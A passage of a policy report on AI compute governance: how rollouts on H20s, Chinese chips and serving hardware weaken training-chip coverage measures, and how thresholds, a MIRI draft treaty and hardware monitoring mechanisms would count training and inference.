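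*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared clusters that mixed H800s and H20s with clusters of only one of these chips, on mathematical reasoning with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At equal budgets, the mixed cluster was 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone and 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as H20s alone. Generating a token cost about 2.7 times as much on an H800 as on an H20, while training on a token cost about three times as much on an H20 as on an H800.

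They also matched the throughput of 24 H800s with a 32-chip mixed cluster. The hourly prices imply that this cluster had 8 H800s and 24 H20s. So the 24 H20s did the work of 16 H800s, or about two-thirds of an H800 each.

Yan and colleagues list the H800's bandwidth as 2 terabytes per second, while Gao and colleagues list 3.35. If the tests used a slower version of the H800, they overstate the H20's advantage over the standard version.

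RollArt's results are more mixed because its tasks were more varied. It compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same in total. On a maths task with few turns and long answers, the H20s took 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. On a game with many turns, the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time, because the model had to keep reading new input. This reading, called prefill, can make up most of the tokens in agents' rollouts. In *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), its share was 77% with one model and 86% with another.

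Gao and colleagues then tried three sets of chips for generation, at nearly equal cost, with 32 H800s always doing the updates:

| Chips for generation | Step time relative to the mixed set |
|---|---|
| 64 H800s and 24 H20s | 1 |
| 72 H800s | 1.12 to 1.37 |
| 208 H20s | 1.30 to 1.68 |

The mixed set did best because the software sent decode-heavy tasks to the H20s and kept prefill-heavy tasks on the H800s.

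These results give a rough value for an H20 in reinforcement learning. The two RollArt rows below assume that step time falls in proportion to generation capacity.

| Way of counting | One H20, in H800s |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 |
| AReaL-Hex, mixed cluster | 0.7 |
| RollArt, H20s do all the generation | about 0.3 |
| RollArt, H20s get only decode-heavy tasks | 0.7 to 1.4 |

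Measuring the H20 by arithmetic speed undervalues it in every case, and measuring it by bandwidth usually overvalues it. The H20 is also worth several times as much when faster chips do the work it does badly, which makes a fixed conversion rate hard to set.

A governance mechanism on the 8 H800s in the AReaL-Hex cluster, but not on its 24 H20s, would cover 69% of the cluster's arithmetic speed and 22% of its memory bandwidth. It would cover 33% of the cluster's capacity if each group of chips is measured by the number of H800s it replaces.

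The Institute for Progress argues that inference chips help to build frontier models, and cites reinforcement learning as one reason. In 2025 it suggested that the United States could control these chips by restricting data-centre chips packaged with any HBM that it already controls as a separate part, or by adding memory bandwidth to the criteria for whether a chip needs a licence.

The experiments support the institute's main point. If China's 1.5 million H20s worked as well as those in AReaL-Hex, they could replace a million H800s, though their combined arithmetic speed equals that of only 224,000 H800s. They would have to be paired with 500,000 H800-class chips. China's other Nvidia chips add up to about 900,000 H100e on the earlier estimates, so this is possible in principle. But the chips belong to many companies, which also need them to serve customers. Nobody knows whether this replacement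 ratio, measured on small models and maths problems, holds for frontier models.

The evidence gives less support to another of the institute's arguments. The institute calculated that the buyers of 1.3 million H20s would need around 500 separate data centres to stay below the US definition of a supercomputer. It thought buyers were unlikely to spread their chips out this way because AI benefits so much from putting chips together. That is a good argument about pretraining, but reinforcement learning rollouts can run on scattered chips.

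### Rollouts on other companies' chips and at other sites

Li and colleagues ran generation on three kinds of chip, Nvidia's H800, Huawei's A910X and the BI-V150 from the Chinese company Iluvatar, but ran model updates only on H800s. At the hourly prices they give, all three chips provide roughly the same arithmetic speed per dollar, but the Chinese chips provide about twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H800.

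| | BI-V150 | A910X | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 96 | 313 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.8 TB/s | 1.9 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Price per hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| TB/s per dollar per hour | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The scheduling software moves long rollouts to the chips that handle them best, usually the H800s, and fills the cheaper chips with many short ones. It generated up to 48% more tokens per second than the best existing system on mixed hardware. A group of 16 Huawei and 16 Iluvatar chips produced the most tokens per dollar, though adding H800s made generation faster.

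These results are for an 8-billion-parameter model. They matter for coverage because an American mechanism on the H800s would detect the updates but not the rollouts on Chinese chips. It might detect neither if a developer used only Huawei's chips. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which Huawei's 910Cs both generate the rollouts and calculate the updates, on software that its developers had already used to train models in the DeepSeek-V4 family.

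Chips that serve customers can also generate rollouts. Companies buy enough of these chips to meet peak demand, so many are partly idle the rest of the time. In a test for the ROSE paper, eight H800s serving a replayed day of real requests used an average of 19% of their computing capacity. The ROSE system uses spare capacity like this for rollouts. It keeps both the customers' model and the model in training on each chip, and gives customers priority when demand jumps. ROSE raised training throughput by 1.3 to 3.3 times over systems with a fixed set of chips, partly because it had more chips to use, and kept customers' response times within their limits.

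With a system like this, there is no correct way to sort chips into "training" and "inference" by their usual use, because a serving chip may contribute to a training run between customer requests.

The chips don't need to be close together either. In ROSE, the serving chips may be in another data centre, and the software sends them only the weights that have changed. Usually more than 95% haven't changed, so an update takes less than 20 seconds even over a 20-gigabit link. *StreamRL* estimates that sending a 72-billion-parameter model over an 80-gigabit link takes under 10 seconds, less than 2% of a step. A slow link still delays training. AReaL-Hex spent about 14% of its time sending weights between H20s and H800s at 1.5 GB per second.

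A training denominator that excludes chips without fast links is therefore right for pretraining and updates, but it omits chips that could generate rollouts. The US rule on remote access has a related weakness, because the small, unconnected foreign sites that could serve a Chinese company's customers could also generate its rollouts. Officials might decide, however, that the sites are connected because they all regularly receive the same new weights.

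### How developers divide their compute

How much this matters depends on what share of their compute developers devote to training, research and customers. Epoch AI's explorer of AI chip users gives median estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
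| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

OpenAI's rank relative to Google DeepMind is uncertain because the estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The estimates count the chips each developer uses, regardless of who owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

OpenAI's split between customers and research was even in 2025, but research and development took the larger share in 2024. Besides the final training run, which produces the finished model, research and development includes trial runs, basic research and generating synthetic training data, which is itself inference. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of research compute at OpenAI in 2024, and at the smaller Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending as they prepared to sell shares. Epoch AI also says the two Chinese companies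 spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

If the pattern held at OpenAI in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of its compute. If they took 30% of research compute, for example, they used 15% of the total. A rule that covers only final runs would then leave out the other 85%, including most of the work used to decide what goes into them.

None of these figures separates rollouts from other research, so they can't show how much of frontier training is now inference. But they show that a developer has a large stock of serving chips it could use for rollouts. If OpenAI moved a tenth of its 2025 inference compute to rollouts, it would add 5% of its total compute to training, a third of what the final runs use in the example.

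### Ord's distinction between deployment and training

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if developers get better results mainly by using more compute for inference, the consequences depend on whether that inference happens while customers use the model or while developers are still training it.

A model can become more capable during deployment by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times, but anyone who wants that capability then needs more compute for each task. A developer whose model needs 100 times as much inference per task can run only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. Stolen or openly published weights become less dangerous, because whoever has them also needs enough compute for the inference. Developers have less need for giant data centres because they can spread inference over many sites, which makes it harder for governments to spot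 frontier work by watching the largest sites.

This strengthens the case for the inference denominator when the concern is how many capable agents somebody can run.

Inference used during training can lastingly improve a model. A developer can have a model solve problems slowly, keep the best solutions and train a new model to reach them quickly. The new model then makes better attempts, and the cycle can repeat. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. At each stage it played 25,000 games against itself with the help of a search through possible moves, then learned to predict what the search had found. At the end, its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s, so the program played at a professional level even without search.

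A model trained this way could be very capable without using extra inference for each customer, so its weights would be as valuable to a thief as before. Outsiders might also not know that the model exists. Ord points out that such training would exceed the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, but the Act requires oversight only once a company deploys the model. Ord therefore favours rules that make developers disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans.

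Ord was unsure whether repeated cycles would work for language models, and they may still stall in fields where, unlike in maths and programming, a program can't check the answers. But reinforcement learning from rollouts already turns inference into lasting capability in a simpler way. It also gives training some of the flexibility that Ord expected only in deployment, because ROSE and StreamRL both generate rollouts far from the main training cluster.

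The practical meaning of a coverage share depends on what uncovered inference chips can do. A chip used in training helps make a better model, which anyone with the weights can then run on other chips. If the chip is used in deployment, it runs a model that already exists, and the benefit ends when the chip stops.

### Training compute as a first screen

The simplest policy is to keep using training compute to find the models that deserve attention. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) considers such thresholds useful for a first screen but not enough for a whole governance system.

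Reinforcement learning by itself weakens these thresholds less than one might expect, because rollouts use little arithmetic. In the 70-billion-parameter example, they account for 20% of the operations, so leaving them out would reduce a total of 10²⁶ FLOP only to 8 × 10²⁵.

Rollouts can make up most of the arithmetic when developers discard many of them. In one of the ROSE team's tests, the system generated up to 5.7 times as many rollouts as the update needed, because it kept only tasks on which some attempts did better than others. At that rate, rollouts would be nearly 60% of the arithmetic. Regulators who set a compute threshold therefore need to specify whether discarded rollouts count toward it. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) thinks the EU's phrase about cumulative training compute may have to be read quite broadly to cover reasoning models, while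 Ord assumes it covers inference during training.

Inference during deployment is a bigger problem. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much inference. That model would fall below both the EU threshold and the old American one of 10²⁶. Many methods stop improving long before they reach that much inference, and few people could afford to use it on every task, but using it on a handful of important tasks might be enough to cause harm.

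A threshold in FLOP is still a reasonable first screen for models, provided it includes the compute used for rollouts. Screening chips the same way works much less well. Twenty-four H20s count as only 3.6 H100-equivalents in a total of training capacity, but in AReaL-Hex they replaced 16 H800s.

### Counting all AI compute

A regulator could count all chips to avoid deciding which ones are for training. ROSE strongly supports this approach because it shows how easily serving chips can join a training run. The figures on research spending also support it, because experiments matter to progress and most of them happen outside final runs.

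The drawback is that the total includes a lot of compute with little connection to frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips enter use three months after they are sold. The five developers' 6.1 million H100e is 38% of that. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and adverts, run smaller models or serve cloud customers. Outside estimates suggest that Meta was using about half of its chips for recommendations in mid-2025.

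A mechanism on every chip at the five developers would therefore have a coverage share of only 38%, even though it would reach nearly all the compute behind the leading American models. A mechanism could also cover the other 62% of the world's compute without reaching any of the chips at those developers. Total compute is a better measure of what someone could do by redirecting chips than of what frontier developers are doing now.

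This gap may shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025, and they have been growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculates that if they had 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years.

Counting everything also leaves the regulator to choose a unit, and that choice changes the H20s' share eightfold.

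### Separate rules for inference

Caputo proposes that governments monitor inference compute, data and new algorithms as well as the scale of pretraining. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or limiting inference. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but Ansari finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings apply to large commercial providers, not to people who run open models on their own machines.

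A more basic difficulty, according to Ord, is that existing thresholds identify dangerous models, whereas a threshold on inference would have to identify dangerous uses of a model that may be harmless when others use it. As a compromise, Ord suggests keeping the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference.

Separate rules would work better for deployment than for reinforcement learning, because rollouts and customer requests are hard to tell apart at the chip level. Gholipour and colleagues note that developers use the same inference software for both. A mechanism that only counts operations or memory traffic would probably not distinguish them, so a developer could report rollouts as customer requests.

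Frequent weight updates might reveal that a chip is generating rollouts. A chip that serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks, while a chip that generates rollouts needs new ones after every step or so, which in the RollArt example was every six minutes. A mechanism that securely recorded each change of weights could therefore help an inspector tell the two apart. Sending only the changes would reduce the traffic, but the weights on the chip would still change. Tracking weight updates would not catch a developer who generates synthetic data with a fixed model, since that looks exactly like serving a customer.

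The bandwidth limit that the Institute for Progress proposed does not require observing what a chip is doing. But it also covers chips used for harmless inference, and the experiments show that bandwidth is a poor measure of how much a chip adds to reinforcement learning on prefill-heavy tasks.

### Scores that combine training and inference

Another option is a single score. Ansari cites work by Watson that calls for a weighted framework covering several sources of capability. Ord gives the simplest version, as a rule of thumb for comparing models:

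effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this is a weighted sum of logarithms. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference scores 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which is the basis for Ord's comparison with a 10²⁷ FLOP model.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives some support for using logarithms. It derives a pattern already found in experiments, that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. But the theory also implies that the best way to use inference depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model, so it gives no reason to expect one weight to work for every task and model.

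Ord cites evidence that ten times as much inference is often worth between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude of pretraining. Depending on where the weight falls in that range, the model in the example is equivalent to one trained with anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas, partly because they obscure who pays for the inference and how many copies of the model can run.

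Even with a perfect weight, the formula could not measure the share of hardware that a mechanism covers. Suppose a mechanism covers 99% of the world's chips, by both arithmetic speed and bandwidth. The world's total of 21 million H100e and 70 million terabytes per second scores 12.8. The uncovered 1% scores 9.4, or 73% of the world's score, because dividing a quantity by 100 subtracts only 2 from its logarithm. Stating bandwidth in gigabytes instead of terabytes would change the 73% to 77%.

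Multiplying the two quantities instead of adding their logarithms fixes the problem with units. But a stock of chips that can't train models at all would then score zero, no matter how many agents it could run or how many rollouts it could generate for a training cluster elsewhere.

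## A proposed international agreement: which clusters and which uses would be covered

A regulator can set separate limits on arithmetic speed and memory, instead of merging them into one score, and cover any group of chips that exceeds either limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) do this in the current text of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that thinks superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do so safely. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

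### Limits on training runs and on unregistered chips

The agreement sets its rules for training by the total arithmetic in a run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The agreement also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train existing models, because many powerful models are already public and nobody can recall them. The main limit is strict, at a tenth of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much compute to train as the main limit allows.

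To enforce these limits, governments would have to place every "covered chip cluster", meaning any cluster that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Owners could keep smaller groups without monitoring.

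Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, they would perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The 16-H100 threshold is far below the 757 H100s that a Chinese customer can rent at one site under the US remote-access rule.

Scher and colleagues judge the risk partly by the absolute number of unmonitored chips. This number matters even more at this low limit than for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A mechanism that covered 99.99% of a world stock of 21 million H100e would miss 2,100 H100e, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six days if someone gathered them in one place.

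The limit of 16 H100s would also have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit equivalent to 16 H100s today would be about five H100s after one year and two after two years. The agreement therefore also restricts research on more efficient training.

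### Sixteen H100s in three units

Sixteen H100s provide 15,824 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 53.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1,280 GB of memory. The agreement sets no limit on bandwidth. Its earlier definition counted only computing capacity. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) recommended adding a memory threshold, and the current text includes one.

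The table shows how many chips of each type an owner could keep under each limit if that limit were the only one. The A100's memory figures come from *SMC-AI* (2026), a study of physics simulations, which gives them for the A800, the version of the A100 for China. The arithmetic column compares 16-bit speeds, except for the Groq 3, where it compares 8-bit speeds.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth (not in the agreement) | Memory capacity |
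|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| A100 | 50 | 26 | 16 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| Ascend 910C | 21 | 16 | 10 |
| B300 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Groq 3 (SRAM) | 25 | 0 | 2,560 |

The H100 has less memory relative to its arithmetic speed than any other HBM chip in the table, so the memory limit is the stricter one for all the others. The two limits differ most for the H20. With a limit on arithmetic alone, an owner could keep 106 unregistered H20s, which match 16 H100s in arithmetic speed but have eight times their memory and bandwidth. By the earlier roofline estimates for conversations of 128,000 tokens, the H20s could produce about 9,000 tokens per second and the H100s about 1,100. The memory limit allows only 13 H20s, which could also produce about 1,100.

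A compute limit treats different chips roughly according to their training capacity, while a memory limit comes closer to treating them according to their inference capacity. If training is the only concern, the memory limit covers some hardware unnecessarily, since 13 H20s have the arithmetic speed of only two H100s. Someone with two ordinary eight-chip H20 servers would have to register them for their 1,536 GB of memory, although they amount to 2.4 H100e.

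Groq chips show why the memory limit can't replace the compute limit. Under a memory capacity limit alone, an owner could keep ten full racks of them, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 1,600 H100s, without being covered. A limit that counted only HBM would never cover Groq chips, which use SRAM instead. A bandwidth limit that included SRAM would be too strict, because it would cover even a single Groq chip. The agreement avoids both problems by covering any cluster that exceeds either its memory limit or its compute limit.

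### Covered for training but not for inference

Registration establishes where a chip is, but inspectors also need to know what it is being used for. A mechanism can rule out large training runs on a chip without revealing anything about the models running on it, so the numerator of a coverage share also depends on the workload.

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to the outside. A slow link can easily carry text, but the corrections that chips exchange during training are too large to send quickly. If each of 128 H100s produces 2,200 tokens per second, at four bytes per token, the pod's output needs only 9 megabits per second. At that rate, sending one set of 16-bit corrections for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is 140 GB, would take about 35 hours.

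Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods because it needs only modified networking equipment, cameras and physical inspections, with no access to anyone's code. It would interfere with images and video, which need more bandwidth than text. If every chip in the world were in such a pod, coverage would be 100% for large training runs and zero for inference.

The draft agreement also lets its technical body limit a chip's arithmetic speed. Limiting an H100 to the H20's speed would make training take nearly seven times as long. Prefill would slow as much as training, but in an eight-chip server with conversations of 4,000 tokens, the maximum decode rate would fall only from about 2,200 to 2,100 tokens per second per chip.

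Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. This is a different list from Ansari's 20 mechanisms for inference. The next table sorts the mechanisms rated for readiness by what they can do about each workload.

| Mechanism | Training | Inference | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training from saved records | Checks a declared run | None | Needs research |
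| Joint cryptographic approval of runs | Blocks unapproved runs | None | Speculative |
| Licences for large runs | Reports or limits runs | None | Reporting ready; hardware version needs research |
| Limits on links between chips | Hinders large runs | Leaves most of it working | Near-term in the network; speculative on the chip |
| Operation counters on the chip | Measures the amount | Measures the amount | Needs research |
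| Cloud usage and billing records | Measures chip-hours | Measures chip-hours | Ready |
| Workload classification | Detects it | Detects it, not its purpose | Ready with cooperative owners; near-term against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Suggests a large run | Can't identify it alone | Ready for coarse detection |
| Secure execution with signed reports | Verifies the code | Verifies the code | Needs research |
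| Tamper-proof guarantee processor | Verifies or limits it | Verifies or limits it | Needs research |
| Location tracking, chip registries, customer identity checks | Show who has the chips, and where | Same | Mostly near-term |
| Physical inspection, cloud access control, export controls, supply-chain controls | Check or restrict access to hardware | Same | Mostly ready |
| Remote attestation, off-switches, remote disablement | Can make use conditional | Same | Mostly need research |

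The mechanisms closest to being ready for use mainly show who has chips and how much they use them. Finding out what a model is doing requires less mature mechanisms, such as a guarantee processor, a secure second processor that sits beside the AI chip and checks its activity. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari expects strong physical security to take several years.

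Even a working device on each chip would not be enough for inspectors to monitor inference, because they also need to know about every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so that they can't leave a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. This could work for a company's secret model, but not for one whose weights are already public.

Some mechanisms that count both workloads still give inference less weight. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's compute twice a year, calculated as

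compute = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An hour of decode at 16% utilisation adds 40% as much to this total as an hour of training at 40% utilisation. The proposal would limit these fairly invasive audits to large customers, for instance those that use more than a certain number of chip-hours in a quarter. Chip-hours are a better screen for inference because an hour counts the same however busy the arithmetic units are.

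### Signals that separate training from inference

Several proposals depend on recognising a workload without reading its code. O'Gara and colleagues list the number of chips, steady use near peak speed and particular patterns of communication as possible signs of frontier training. Chips serving customers are used less steadily, because their workload follows demand and they often wait for data from memory.

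Power use reflects some of the same differences. A large training run draws high power steadily, and Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model whose training consumed about 3,600 kWh per day. But climate simulations and other scientific computing can draw power in a similar way. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Combining signals such as power, network traffic and memory bandwidth helps to identify AI training. Ansari reports that classifiers using such measurements have done this with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That is impressive for a cooperative data centre but not enough for a treaty. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 clusters and ten are secretly training. A classifier that is right 95% of the time about both violators and innocent clusters will flag nine or ten of the violators and about 500 innocent clusters. Nobody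 has systematically tested how accurate the classifiers are when an operator tries to deceive them.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that high-level signals alone would stop a determined state, which could disguise training as inference if it accepted a slower run. They propose letting inspectors briefly review the code while recording the chips' power use during an approved task. Afterwards, inspectors would only need to check that the power use still matched the recording.

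Training and inference workloads are also becoming more alike. Large models need constant communication between chips even to answer users, and chips generating rollouts for reinforcement learning can look like chips serving customers. Training methods that require less communication also weaken the network signal. Ansari cites start-ups that have pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, although it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

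Inspectors may also have to judge what inference is being used for. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence, but that a model able to automate a substantial part of AI research would require controls on inference. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so an agreement signed today would probably need those controls.

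### One registration line for every use

The best argument for registering all clusters above a single size threshold is that nobody has to predict how their owners will use them. Scher and colleagues avoid defining an "AI chip". Their agreement would cover any sufficiently large cluster that its owner could configure to train or run AI. An owner could not escape registration by calling a cluster an inference service, and inspectors would already know where the chips were if governments later decided to control inference.

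A low threshold creates many more sites to find and inspect. A building with 100,000 H100s is one site, but the same chips housed separately in groups of 17 would make nearly 6,000. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They describe their own proposed threshold of 16 chips as challenging.

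Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How to Catch a GPU*, which compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. They think inspectors could control chips in known facilities at almost any threshold, because they could cut the power as a last resort, though the cost would rise as the threshold fell. But at lower thresholds, inspectors could no longer reliably find hidden facilities. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has publicly located only 15% of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count. However, it looked only for large facilities, and it traced 15.7 million chips to an owner.

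The paperwork would be heavy for a small owner. Governments would have 120 days to locate and consolidate all covered clusters, and would have to update their registers at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip, and count a broken chip as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and then move to smaller ones, but warn that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

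Loss of privacy may be the hardest drawback to reduce. Inspectors would initially need continuing physical access, and some clusters hold personal data, trade secrets or military information. A threshold based on computing capacity would also cover intelligence agencies' computers that have nothing to do with AI. Ansari notes that countries that import their chips may resist controls that give chip-producing states power over them.

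The agreement would require all clusters above the threshold to be registered, but monitoring would vary by site. A former frontier training site might get the closest attention, while a sensitive military site could have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This would reduce the intrusion, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries might see the unequal treatment as unfair.
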